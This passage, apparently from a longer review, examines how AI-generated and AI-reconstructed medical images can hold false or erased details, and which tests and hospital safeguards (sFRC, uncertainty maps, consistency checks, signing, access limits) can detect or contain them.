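Newer generators can produce a whole X-ray from a written description. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues with 17 radiologists from six countries. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had made some of them. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that when the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 mentioned AI-generated images.

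Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they correctly identified 75% of the images as real or synthetic on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference to their scores. They diagnosed both real and synthetic images with about 92% accuracy, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*.

Generated images are harder to recognise as synthetic when they start from a real scan. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, made 640 chest X-rays from text alone and another 640 by adding disease to a real person's normal X-ray. Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the text-only X-rays as synthetic, but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. They wrongly called 7.6% of real X-rays synthetic.

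Each radiologist then looked again at the fakes they had missed in the second group, each shown beside a real X-ray of the same disease. They picked out the fake in 79% of pairs for one generator and 84% for the other. Guessing would have given 50%, and the radiologists now knew that one image in each pair was synthetic, so these figures make the improvement look larger than it was.

Synthetic MRI images can be at least as difficult to recognise. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* used a network to generate one type of MRI image from others. Two experienced neuroradiologists recognised 19.3% of the synthetic images but also called about 17% of the real ones synthetic, so they did little better than guessing.

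### From fake images to reconstruction errors

In these experiments, readers had to decide whether an image was real. With AI reconstruction, a network has helped make every image, and the reader needs to know whether a particular detail is false. A radiologist could be excellent at telling real images from fake ones and still miss an erased nodule.

The clues also differ between synthetic and reconstructed images. Tordjman says synthetic X-rays often look "too perfect", with overly smooth bones, symmetrical lungs and unusually clean fractures. In a reconstructed scan, most of the anatomy is the patient's, so an error may affect only a small area. Smoothness is a poor clue to such an error because the network smooths correct images too. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that these errors are harder to spot, since readers recognised fewer fakes when more of the image came from a real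 person.

But the experiments could also make reconstruction errors look more deceptive than they are. Networks designed to add or remove disease convincingly produced the altered mammograms and the altered scans that radiologists read in the CT-GAN study. Reconstruction networks are not designed to do this, and many of their errors will be in places where they cannot affect a diagnosis. The readers also mostly judged single images, without the other sequences and earlier scans they would have at work.

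Neither kind of experiment measures how often radiologists catch reconstruction errors. To measure this, researchers could collect AI-reconstructed scans with errors confirmed against complete measurements, mix them with correct ones, and have radiologists report the full examinations as they normally would. The researchers would need to include both added and missing lesions and give the results for each separately.

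### Images that go to other software first

Software may use the image before a person sees it. At Stanford, an AI-reconstructed heart MRI can go straight to a second algorithm, according to AuntMinnie. DICOM is adding a category for CT images that are intended for processing by software and that radiologists' displays would typically ignore. One use is in multi-energy CT, where software calculates several kinds of diagnostic image from one scan. Mammography already has such a category.

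How much a reconstruction error matters depends on what the next program does with the image. A triage program moves scans with urgent findings to the top of the radiologist's list. If reconstruction adds a false bleed, the scan moves up and a radiologist soon looks at it. A scan whose real bleed was erased is not moved up, and the radiologist who eventually reads it sees the same image, with the bleed missing.

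An error in the image carries over into treatment planning. *Multidisciplinary quantitative and qualitative assessment of IDH-mutant gliomas* notes that radiotherapy teams use MRI to outline the tumour and nearby organs, help calculate the dose and position the patient, while surgeons use it for navigation. A small shift in a tumour's edge might not change the diagnosis but could change which tissue receives radiation. A doctor who checked the outline against the same MRI would miss the error, because the two would match.

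Zhou and colleagues tested how often altered mammograms mislead diagnostic software. They altered 363 mammograms that their program had classified correctly, and its classification changed in 251 cases (69.1%). The program found no cancer in 42 of the 44 images from which they had removed it, and reported cancer in 209 of the 319 healthy images to which they had added it. They tested only one program, which they had built themselves and which detected only 59.5% of the real cancers in the test set. The alterations were also deliberate, so the result shows that a convincing false image can mislead a program, but not how the program would respond to ordinary AI reconstruction.

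In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, tumour outlines barely changed on AI-reconstructed scans, but the reconstruction program AIR Recon DL shifted measurements of the hippocampus. A program may therefore work well for large, high-contrast structures and still give biased measurements of small ones.

Diagnostic programs can also test the reconstruction itself. *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI* used existing diagnostic AI to assess reconstructed prostate scans, instead of relying on visual quality alone. This is quicker than a large reader study, but the program may respond to different features than a radiologist does.

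Even conventional processing can interfere with the next program that uses the image. Shea's list includes a warning that PURE, a GE filter that evens out brightness across an MRI image, may alter the results of CADstream, a program that processes MRI scans. For scans that track changes over time, the advice is to switch PURE off or apply it to every series. The radiologist might see nothing wrong, because the filter makes the image look better.

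Professional guidance tends to treat image reconstruction and image analysis separately. The *Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, from the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, covers triage, detection and measurement software but excludes AI used in image acquisition or reconstruction. A hospital could follow the document when it tests a measurement program without considering whether a new reconstruction network has changed the images that program receives.

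## Can automatic tests detect altered detail?

Radiologists rarely have a second image good enough to expose an altered detail, and some images go into other software before anyone looks at them. A program that flagged doubtful areas would help in both cases. Developers already score reconstructed images automatically, but the usual scores average over the whole image, so a small lesion barely affects them.

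### Why whole-image scores miss small lesions

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares a reconstruction with a reference image:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value. MSE, the mean squared error, is the squared difference between the two images, averaged over all pixels. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

Suppose an image has 256 by 256 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels is 0.1 brighter than the tissue around it. A network erases the lesion and reproduces everything else perfectly. The squared error is 0.01 in each of the lesion's 25 pixels, or 0.25 in total. Dividing by 65,536 pixels gives an MSE of about 0.0000038 and a PSNR of about 54 dB. Another network keeps the lesion but is off by 0.01 in every pixel, which few people would notice. Its PSNR is 40 dB, so the image without the lesion scores 14 dB higher.

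The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, then averages the results, so a few bad windows barely change the score. *HalluGen* (2025) tested the scores PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS on brain tumour scans and on a collection of non-medical images. All three scores were better for images containing diffusion-model hallucinations than for correct but slightly blurred images.

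Buğday and colleagues tried to use such scores to detect their own attack on raw MRI data. A hospital would have no reference image, so they compared each network's reconstruction with a total-variation reconstruction of the same data. An attack that made the two images differ more than usual would have produced a poor score. But the scores for clean and manipulated scans overlapped almost completely. The SSIM values for one network on brain scans had an unusual cluster near 10%, but even there the overlap was too large for reliable detection. One likely reason is that the two methods treat noise and edges differently throughout the image, and these ordinary differences outweigh the effect of a small false detail.

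### Comparing images patch by patch

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, proposed a more local test in March 2026. They work at the FDA, but the method is research and not agency policy. Scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC) compares an AI image with a reference image in five steps:

1. The program cuts both images into small patches that cover the same tissue, for example 64 by 64 pixels each.
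2. It uses a Fourier transform to break each patch into striped patterns, and groups patterns of similar fineness into rings. The inner rings hold coarse patterns and the outer rings hold fine ones.
3. It calculates how well the two patches match in each ring.
4. It finds the crossing frequency, which is the fineness at which the match drops below a set level (0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI in these experiments).
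5. If the crossing frequency is at or below a second limit, the hallucination threshold, the program flags the patch.

The match in step 3 is

FRC(ring) = Σ F₁(q) F₂*(q) / √( Σ |F₁(q)|² × Σ |F₂(q)|² )

F₁(q) and F₂(q) are complex numbers that give the strength and position of pattern q in the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum runs over the patterns in one ring. The result is 1 if the two patches have the same patterns in the same proportions, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The denominator cancels out differences in overall strength, so a lesion on a plain background could fade to half its contrast and the result would still be 1.

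The test concentrates on patterns of medium fineness. Coarse patterns usually match even when a patch contains a hallucination. The finest patterns are mostly noise, so they would differ even between two full scans of the same patient.

To set the hallucination threshold, experts first mark hallucinations in a few images. The program finds the crossing frequency x of each marked patch and places the threshold just above the highest:

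threshold = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ) + ε

where ε is a tiny positive number. If three marked patches crossed at 0.22, 0.28 and 0.34, the threshold would be just over 0.34, and the program would flag all three. For CT, Kc and colleagues marked plaque-like spots, indentations and distorted small structures in five images, after consulting a medical officer. The rule gave a threshold of 0.35 cycles per millimetre. They lowered it to 0.33, about a third of the finest detail the pixels could hold, because the test still caught all three kinds of error.

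Expert marks are an unreliable basis for automatic tests. In *HalluGen*, two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images, and their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What sFRC found in CT and MRI

For the CT experiment, Kc and colleagues trained a network called SRGAN to restore images they had reduced to a quarter of their normal resolution. The training images came from six patients and were conventionally reconstructed with a filter that makes images look smooth. The researchers then tested SRGAN on 188 images from another patient, reconstructed once with the same filter and once with a sharper one not used in training. They repeated the test with a more advanced network, SR-WGAN, and with bicubic interpolation, which enlarges images by a fixed formula.

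For MRI, they used the U-Net that Bhadra and colleagues had trained on adult brains and applied it to simulated single-coil scans of children at threefold undersampling. They set the threshold on one image, using Bhadra's hallucination maps instead of expert marks, and tested it on four others.

| Images | Method | PSNR | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, familiar filter | SRGAN | 36.7 dB | 3.7% |
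| CT, familiar filter | SR-WGAN | 39.9 dB | 4.2% |
| CT, familiar filter | Bicubic interpolation | 33.9 dB | 36.8% |
| CT, unfamiliar filter | SRGAN | 33.7 dB | 6.5% |
| CT, unfamiliar filter | SR-WGAN | 36.1 dB | 7.5% |
| CT, unfamiliar filter | Bicubic interpolation | 32.9 dB | 39.0% |
| MRI, all measurements | Inverse Fourier transform | 30.5 dB | 1.0% |
| MRI, one-third of measurements | Inverse Fourier transform | 27.7 dB | 30.6% |
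| MRI, one-third of measurements | U-Net | 28.2 dB | 21.9% |
| MRI, one-third of measurements | Total variation | 28.1 dB | 21.4% |

For both CT networks, the test flagged about 75% to 80% more patches on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones. SR-WGAN had a higher PSNR than SRGAN on both sets but also more flagged patches. Kc and colleagues say SR-WGAN may have hallucinated more, or the test may have raised more false alarms.

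Some of the flagged errors could matter to a patient. In one CT image, SRGAN turned fat into what looked like air, and radiologists are trained to look for even small amounts of air where it does not belong. In the MRI scans, the U-Net thickened grey matter, lost a fold in the brain's surface and removed a small dark spot. A medical officer who helped review the flagged MRI patches found an anomaly in most of them.

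sFRC responds to any mismatch in moderately fine detail, whether or not it would fool a radiologist, so the percentages are not rates of convincing false detail. For example, it flagged more than a third of the patches from bicubic interpolation, which mainly blurs an image. Kc and colleagues found that ordinary artifacts such as distortion and noise also cause it to flag most of an image, and they recommend whole-image scores for those artifacts.

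The test also missed errors. On one CT slice, it did not flag several hallucinated patches, although it flagged the same regions a few slices further on. On an MRI scan, it missed damage that total variation had done to the fornices, two bundles of nerve fibres deep in the brain.

Kc and colleagues did not measure a false alarm rate. The nearest figure is the 1% of patches flagged in MRI images made from all the measurements, but that is only two patches out of 196. They found that patches of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller caused more false alarms, while patches of 96 by 96 or larger hid real errors. The CT results may also look somewhat better than they should, because the five images used to set the threshold came from the same patient as the test images.

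The choice of threshold can affect whether sFRC flags anything at all. In a third experiment, Kc and colleagues tested PAIL, a recent method that combines a network with the physics of CT, on a scan with only 36 views. At a threshold of 0.33, sFRC flagged nothing. With a threshold of 0.50 and smaller patches, it flagged several areas, and a medical officer confirmed errors that included false dark bands and a blurred bowel wall. A product's hallucination rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the threshold. Kc and colleagues suggest plotting the rate over a range of thresholds, but they have not yet validated such a curve.

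### Tests for the laboratory

Because sFRC needs a reference image, it suits developers and regulators better than hospitals treating patients. A developer can take a complete scan, delete some of the measurements, and compare the network's image from the remaining data with the image from the full data. Both images show the patient in the same position. With two separate scans, slight movement between them could make the images match less well and cause false alarms.

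The Hallucination Index also needs to know the truth. Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, start from the idea that noise alone is not a hallucination. They add noise to the true image many times, which gives a collection of imperfect images without hallucinations. They then run the AI method many times on noisy measurements of the same object and calculate the Hellinger distance between the two collections:

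H = √( 1 − ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx )

Here p(x) is the probability that the AI method produces image x, and q(x) is the probability of getting x by adding noise to the true image. H is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap.

The researchers tested the index on 1,000 electron microscope images of brain cells, with 64 simulated noisy versions of each. As a diffusion model removed more noise, the mean squared error fell but the index rose. Stopping the model early left more noise in the image and less false structure. Better measurements lowered both the error and the index.

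Any method claimed to produce a noise-free image automatically scores 100% on the index. The index can also miss local errors. In the children's MRI scans, Kc and colleagues calculated a Hellinger distance of 0.230 for the U-Net images and 0.264 for images from complete measurements, so the worse images got the better score. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) adapts the index to PET scans and recommends calculating it over small patches. In its example, the lower index coincided with fewer hallucinated artifacts.

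Developers can also test whether reconstruction preserves a specific lesion. Granstedt and colleagues caution that doctors sometimes use one image for several tasks, and improving it for one task may make it less useful for another.

### Checking an image against its own measurements

A hospital needs tests that work without a reference image. The simplest is a data-consistency check. A program calculates what the scanner would have measured if the reconstruction were correct, then compares the result with the raw data. If the difference is larger than noise can explain, the image must be wrong somewhere.

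A data-consistency check cannot detect a false detail that lies in the null space, because such a detail does not change the measurements. In the two-pixel example with a reading of 10, the check would reject an image of (9,3) because its pixels add up to 12. It would pass both (9,1) and (5,5), regardless of which one matched the patient.

How much the check detects therefore depends on the scan. In the eightfold-accelerated brain scans that Iagaru and colleagues simulated, it would have detected an invented mass, which clearly affects the data, but not an invented pineal cyst. The check is probably most useful for image-to-image networks inside the scanner, since unrolled networks already make this comparison while reconstructing the image. An enhancement server that receives only finished images cannot run it.

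The check could also help detect some kinds of tampering. If someone added a nodule to a finished CT scan, as Mirsky and colleagues did, the altered image would no longer match a full set of raw data. The hospital would have to keep the raw data, and the check would not help if the attacker had falsified those too. Iagaru and colleagues used consistency checks on stored research scans but did not test them as a warning system in a hospital.

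### Comparing several reconstructions

Another approach is to reconstruct several images from the same measurements and look for places where they differ. Buğday and colleagues did a test of this kind when they compared a network with total variation, but they reduced each pair of images to a single score. A map of the differences might work better, but a radiologist would have to distinguish a false detail from many harmless differences in sharpness.

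Diffusion models can produce many different images from one set of measurements. If a spot appears in some but not others, the data do not settle whether it is real. However, agreement between the images is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 99 of every 100 patients with a reading of 10 are healthy, and an ideal diffusion model draws 16 images for each patient. The chance that at least one image shows a lesion is

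1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

This chance is the same whether or not the patient has a lesion. So for 85% of patients with one, all 16 images would show healthy tissue.

Real models have further problems. Iagaru and colleagues warn that if a model's images drift from what real patients look like, a false detail can appear with high apparent confidence. *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* (Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that force every image to match the measurements exactly also copy the same measurement noise into every image. A tumour-detection program that treats agreement between the images as certainty can then raise a false alarm over healthy tissue. Tricard and colleagues tested these methods on simulated scans, so their results do not show how a disagreement test would perform in a hospital.

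### Uncertainty maps with a guarantee

An uncertainty map gives each pixel a range of likely values, and a wide range marks a part of the image that may be wrong. In *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) built such maps for the unrolled network E2E-VarNet. They trained two additional networks to predict the lower and upper ends of each pixel's range, then calibrated the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses examples whose true values are known. For the brain networks, these were 689 scans with complete measurements. The researchers multiplied every range by the same factor, chosen so that enough of the true pixel values fell inside. The target appears to have been 90%.

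The networks predicted ranges that were too narrow, so calibration was necessary. For brain images, it widened the ranges by 31% at twofold acceleration and by 87% at tenfold acceleration. Once the calibration factor is fixed, the map can be computed without a reference image.

The researchers tested the maps by comparing them with the true errors in 558 brain scans and 99 knee scans. The table gives the average correlation, where 1 means that uncertainty and error rise and fall together perfectly.

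| Acceleration | Brain | Knee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.91 | not tested |
| 10 | 0.90 | not tested |

An older method that predicts only the size of the error reached 0.69 for brains and 0.24 for knees at fourfold acceleration. In some example images, the new maps also showed high uncertainty around disease and artifacts.

The guarantee is limited because it concerns only the average over all pixels. If 10% of the pixels in a 256 by 256 image may fall outside their ranges, about 6,550 pixels can be wrong. The lesion in the PSNR example covers 25 pixels, so the map could be wrong about all of them and still meet the target.

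The extra networks also receive only the finished reconstruction, not the raw data. If E2E-VarNet replaces a tumour with convincing healthy tissue, they can mark the area as doubtful only if similar images were often wrong there during training. The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble those used for calibration, which may not be true of a child or a patient with a rare disease. The tests used stored scans from the fastMRI collection, not patients in a working hospital.

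*CUTE-MRI* (2025) applies the same kind of calibration to a clinical measurement taken from the image. The scanner could keep collecting data until the range for that measurement was narrow enough, so difficult cases would get longer scans. This range is closer to what a doctor needs to know, but the guarantee is still an average, now over patients. If five in every 100 patients had a rare tumour, a 90% guarantee could hold even if the range was wrong for all five.

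### Detecting unfamiliar scans

Networks tend to make more errors on scans unlike their training data, so a program could warn the hospital when a scan looks unfamiliar. *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025) describes a way to do this using only the noisy, incomplete measurements. The researchers took a diffusion model trained on brain images and measured how well it fitted 50 brain scans. They set the warning threshold so that 95% of those scans fell below it, then tested the method on another 50 brain scans and 50 knee scans. The method distinguished the brain scans from the knee scans very well at both fourfold and eightfold acceleration.

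Telling a knee from a brain is easy, and the hospital already knows which one it scanned. A more useful test would include children's brains, metal implants or unusual positions such as the stretched hip joint in Bern. A small tumour in an otherwise ordinary brain would be even harder to detect, because nearly everything else in the scan would look normal. The researchers set the alarm to go off for about 5% of ordinary scans, which would mean about two false alarms a day in a hospital that scanned 40 brains daily. The experiment used simulated single-coil scans, so it is weak evidence of how many real problems the alarm would catch in a hospital.

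Familiar scans can also contain errors. The detector cannot show which part of an image is wrong, so its main use would be to prompt staff to repeat a scan with more measurements or a conventional method.

### Testing one suspected detail

The feasible set contains all the realistic images that could have produced a patient's measurements. Iagaru and colleagues propose two ways to use it as a warning system.

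The automatic version searches a large collection of scans for images that would give nearly the same measurements as the patient's. If it finds two that differ in an important way, no reconstruction from those measurements can be trusted about that difference. The search is conclusive only if the collection contains suitable images, and it found no usable pairs in the fastMRI brain scans.

In the manual version, the radiologist starts with a question, such as whether the network could have missed a cyst in a particular place. The program first checks that the reconstruction agrees with the measurements. It then pastes in the null-space part of a cyst from another patient's scan. If the result still looks like a real patient with a cyst, the measurements cannot rule one out. If the cyst is unrecognisable, the network could not have missed it while staying consistent with the data. The same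 procedure can test whether a cyst in the reconstruction might be false, by replacing it with ordinary tissue.

Of the tests that work without a reference image, this is the only one that deals directly with the null space. It can show whether the scan data are sufficient to determine if the patient has the cyst, but not whether the cyst is there. It also requires the raw data, an exact model of the scanner and someone who suspects a particular detail. When a lesion has been erased, often nobody has a reason to suspect one. Iagaru and colleagues tried the procedure on stored brain scans and did not test it with radiologists at work.

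Any of these tests may work well for accidental errors but fail against an attacker who has a copy of it. Buğday and colleagues chose not to train a network to detect their manipulated scans because attackers have repeatedly defeated such detectors by including them when calculating the perturbation.

### Methods designed to hallucinate less

Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) changed the reconstruction itself. Their paper, *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS*, describes an AI method for enhancing images from weak, inexpensive MRI scanners. An ordinary network makes a first version of the enhanced image, and a diffusion model then refines it. After each refinement step, the program corrects the image so that a blurred, low-contrast copy of it would match the original scan.

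The refinement raised a U-Net's average SSIM only from 0.87 to 0.89 on simulated scans like those in the training data, but from 0.80 to 0.86 on scans with lower contrast or resolution than the network was trained on. Because such scores can miss hallucinations, Kim and colleagues also measured brain structures. The refinement reduced volume errors by more than 15% in several small structures, including the hippocampus. Refining an image took about 37 seconds, compared with 196 for a standard diffusion method.

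The correction step works only as well as the program's estimate of how the weak scanner degrades an image. It also leaves the diffusion model to fill in the null space, and that model was trained on research brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. The volume results do not show what happens to a tumour that is unlike anything in those scans.

Tricard and colleagues address that problem more directly. They found that models trained on normal images can weaken or erase a lesion even when the scanner has measured it. Their method, selective anchoring, compares two quantities for each component of the image: how much it varies between healthy people, and how much noise there is in its measurement. If the ratio of the two variances is r, a simple statistical model that balances the measurement against what is normal keeps only

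r / (1 + r)

of any departure from the normal average. At r = 1, half of a lesion's signal in that component disappears, and at r = 9, a tenth does. Selective anchoring fixes the components with a high enough r at their measured values and lets the model fill in only the rest.

The researchers tested this on scans of real brain tumours, with simulated undersampling that kept 32 or 64 of 256 k-space lines. A program looked for tumours by comparing each reconstruction with an estimate of how the same brain would look if healthy. Averaged over eight diffusion and related methods, anchoring raised the share of tumours detected from 38.8% to 47.5%, at one false mark per four slices. With alarm thresholds set in advance on healthy scans, detection rose from 20.2% to 44.1%. More than half of the tumours still went undetected, and anchoring does not protect the parts of a tumour that the scanner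 did not measure.

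## What hospitals, manufacturers and regulators can require

No automatic test can yet identify which details of a patient's scan are false, so most proposed safeguards concern how people choose, use and protect the software. Some would catch the network's own mistakes and others would keep attackers out, but few would do both.

### Testing before use and after updates

Karaś and colleagues want each hospital to test its own combination of scanner, settings and software version before it relies on a fast protocol. The most direct way is to scan some patients with both the fast protocol and the conventional one. Adding a conventional knee scan for each of 100 patients would take about 17 hours of scanner time, if each scan takes 9 minutes 56 seconds, as at NYU. A test of that size would almost certainly include at least one case of a fault that affects one patient in 20, such as one caused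 by poor settings, but hospitals would have to pool their results to find rare errors.

The choice of what to measure matters as much as the number of patients. Granstedt and colleagues prefer to test performance on a particular task, such as detecting a lesion, using scans of patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed.

A hospital can also set a maximum acceleration for each body part and patient group. The evidence supports different limits for different patients, since readers missed more injuries in children's knees and Johnson would not use the NYU network on patients with metal implants. Bosbach and colleagues argue that beyond some acceleration, too few measurements remain for a reliable image. As of 2024, no standard defined the limits within which hospitals could use such tools.

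A limit on the acceleration factor alone would not have prevented the false finding in Bern, because the smaller pixels also made the fast scan noisier. The signal in each pixel is proportional to its area, and noise averages out with the square root of the scan time. If the other settings were equal, the signal-to-noise ratio of the fast scan relative to the slow one was roughly

(0.24 × 0.27) / (0.44 × 0.63) × √(123 / 183) ≈ 0.19

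The network therefore started with data about five times as noisy for its pixel size. A useful limit would cover acceleration, pixel size and averaging together. In CT, the equivalent limit is a minimum dose, which would need to be higher for larger patients. Granstedt and colleagues note that raising the dose for these patients is consistent with the rule of keeping radiation as low as reasonably achievable.

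Software updates call for another test, which would not require scanning patients again. A hospital could store the raw data from 50 earlier examinations and process them with both the old and the new version. Both versions would use the same measurements, so movement and scanner settings could not explain a difference in the results. The comparison would reveal a shift like the one in measured hippocampus size, but probably not a backdoor.

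### Keeping something for comparison

In Bern, the false defect was found because the hospital had also acquired a slower, conventional series. Doing this for every patient would cancel the time saved by the network, since the two hip series together took 5 minutes 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 3 seconds for the conventional one alone.

Keeping one unaccelerated series in a longer examination adds less scan time. Suppose the NYU knee protocol consisted of five equally long series. Leaving one at its old speed would raise the AI scan time from 5 minutes 33 seconds to about 6 minutes 26 seconds and preserve 80% of the time saved. This would help only with findings visible in that series. The prostate study offers some support for keeping one, because detection fell less when readers also had an unaccelerated type of image.

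A conventional reconstruction of the fast scan's raw data takes no extra scan time. It can expose a detail that the network added, but it may not show a lesion that the network erased, because it lacks the measurements that the fast scan skipped. It also gives radiologists more to read. If they spent 30 seconds on it per examination, a scanner with 20 patients a day would add ten minutes to their daily reading. A hospital could instead store the conventional version and open it when a finding would lead to surgery or another serious decision.

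Retained raw data would let the hospital make that second version later. For a fourfold-accelerated knee series, the scanner might record 92 lines of 640 points with 15 coils for each of 30 slices. At 8 bytes per value, this comes to

92 × 640 × 15 × 30 × 8 ≈ 212 million bytes

or 212 megabytes. The 30 finished images, at 320 by 320 pixels and 2 bytes each, would take up about 6. With five series per patient and 20 patients a day, one scanner would produce about 6 terabytes of raw data a year. Keeping the data for only a month would take about half a terabyte, which is a modest amount for a hospital archive. A harder problem is that staff need the manufacturer's software to read the data and repeat the reconstruction, possibly in the version the hospital used at the time.

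With the raw data, a radiologist could also ask for the scan to be reconstructed without the network, but only if they know that one was used. A hospital can put "AI reconstruction" and the software version in the name of every series reconstructed this way without waiting for a change to the DICOM standard. Bosbach and colleagues point out that no standard existed for this kind of documentation. Adding a label takes almost no effort and gives the radiologist a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show which parts of the image to check.

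When someone suspects a false detail, the hospital should save the raw data before the scanner deletes them. An incident report that contains the raw data, settings and software version would let the manufacturer reproduce the error. With only the finished image, the manufacturer may be unable to tell a network error from a scanning fault.

### Review by a person or a second AI

Bosbach and colleagues suggest that a person, or a second or third independent AI tool, could review reconstructed images as one safety measure. They did not test this.

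There is evidence that human review works for other kinds of medical AI. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) cites studies of programs that mark possible lung nodules on chest X-rays. False positives made up 5.8% to 27.6% of the results before a radiologist's review and 2.4% to 12.6% afterwards. However, those radiologists could check each mark against the original X-ray, whereas a person reviewing an AI reconstruction has no independent image to compare it with unless the hospital provides one.

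A second AI tool is a useful check on the first only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two networks erases a lesion in one patient in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would erase the lesion in about one patient in a million. But if nine-tenths of the errors occurred because the scanner had barely registered the lesion, both networks would probably replace it with ordinary tissue in those cases. The two images would then agree but be wrong in about nine patients in 10,000, compared with ten in 10,000 for a single network.

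A second network would be more independent if it had a different design and were trained on different data. New measurements would help more, because a second network that uses the same raw data is limited by the same null space. For an important finding, a short additional scan is therefore likely to be more informative than a second reconstruction from the original scan.

### Protecting the image and the software

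Digital signatures make it possible to detect later changes to an image. The scanner runs the finished file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code, and signs the code with a private key. Changing one pixel from 412 to 413 gives a completely different code. The archive checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the file since it was signed.

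An enhancement server complicates signing because it changes the pixels, so the scanner's signature is no longer valid for the new series. The server needs its own signing key, and the archive has to keep the original series with its original signature. At the European Congress of Radiology, Cuocolo recommended recording every change to the data and embedding watermarks in the images, according to MedicalExpo e-Magazine. A hospital would have to check that its denoising network does not remove the watermarks.

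Encryption prevents someone on the network from reading or changing scans on their way to the archive. It would have defeated the small device that Mirsky and colleagues connected to a hospital's network, provided that the scanner and the archive also verified each other's identity. It would not stop someone who had taken over the scanner or the enhancement server, because both process the unencrypted image.

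Least-privilege access, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task requires, limits the damage in that case. An enhancement server needs to read incoming series and add new ones, but it does not need to delete originals or open other patients' records. Brendan Kelly, another speaker on the congress panel, proposed a stricter rule for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. If an agent reads information from a less trusted source, its permissions should drop to the level of that source.

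A scanner can check that a network's file carries the manufacturer's signature before loading it. This blocks a substituted file, but not an official one that was already corrupt when the manufacturer signed it. Cuocolo recommended tests in which ethical hackers and clinical specialists try to break a system before it is used. The specialists matter because some manipulated images look wrong only to someone who knows the disease.

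A software bill of materials lists the software packages in a product. When researchers find a flaw in a common library such as DCMTK, a hospital with these lists can quickly find which of its machines contain the library. The lists don't usually describe the scans used to train a network, so they offer little protection against poisoned training data.

Audit logs record who opened, changed or sent a scan. They rarely prevent an attack, but they can help a hospital work out afterwards which images to distrust. That would be valuable to a hospital facing the extortion scheme Cuocolo described. The hospital has to store the logs on a separate machine, or an intruder with administrator rights could erase them.

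### The Bern scan with these protections in place

Suppose the Bern hospital had acquired only the fast series, with every protection against attack in place. The neural network file on the scanner matches the manufacturer's copy. The scanner signs the images and sends them over an encrypted connection, and the archive confirms the signature. The access log shows nothing unusual, and the series name includes a label for AI reconstruction. A radiologist sees damaged cartilage on eleven neighbouring slices, knows that the patient has hip pain, and approves the report.

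Every protection has worked, but the report still describes damage that the patient probably does not have. The signature proves that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it, but the false defect was already in the image by then. The radiologist's approval adds no evidence about the joint, because the radiologist had no other image to compare it with.

An attack would leave different traces depending on where it happened. The table shows which checks would expose each problem.

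| Check | Network makes an error | Someone alters the signed image | Someone swaps the network | Someone falsifies the raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the image | No | Yes | No | No |
| Signature on the network file | No | No | Yes, unless the official copy is corrupt | No |
| Conventional reconstruction of the same raw data | Often, for added details | Yes, if the measurements show the detail | Often, for added details | No |
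| Separate unaccelerated series | Yes, if it shows the same tissue well | Only if the attacker left it unchanged | Often | Only if the attacker left it unchanged |
| Second AI on the same raw data | Only if it errs differently | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Radiologist with one image | Only if it looks wrong | Only if it looks wrong | Only if it looks wrong | Only if it looks wrong |

False raw data are the hardest to guard against. The scanner could digitally sign the measurements as it records them, which would expose later changes. But if an attacker already controlled the scanner, only a scan on another machine would help.

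### Clearance in the United States

Most reconstruction software reaches American hospitals through the FDA's 510(k) process, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new product less safe or effective or raise different questions of safety. The law does not generally require a clinical trial.

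For MRI products, FDA guidance recommends phantom measurements, along with sample patient images that a radiologist considers good enough for diagnosis. This evidence can show that a network removes noise and keeps edges sharp, but it cannot rule out rare errors. A manufacturer may also compare a new version with an earlier AI product, and that comparison may miss any weakness the two share.

The FDA published more specific guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025, but it is still a draft. Its appendices include an example model card, a short summary of an AI model for users. A model card that described the training scans would partly meet the Bern doctors' request, although they wanted access to the data itself. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance is one of the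 agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

FDA guidance describes what the agency recommends, and even the final version of the draft will not be binding. Alshahrani and Behzad therefore overstate the legal force of the draft and the FDA's guidance on updates when they write that the two make managing hallucinations an obligation throughout a product's life.

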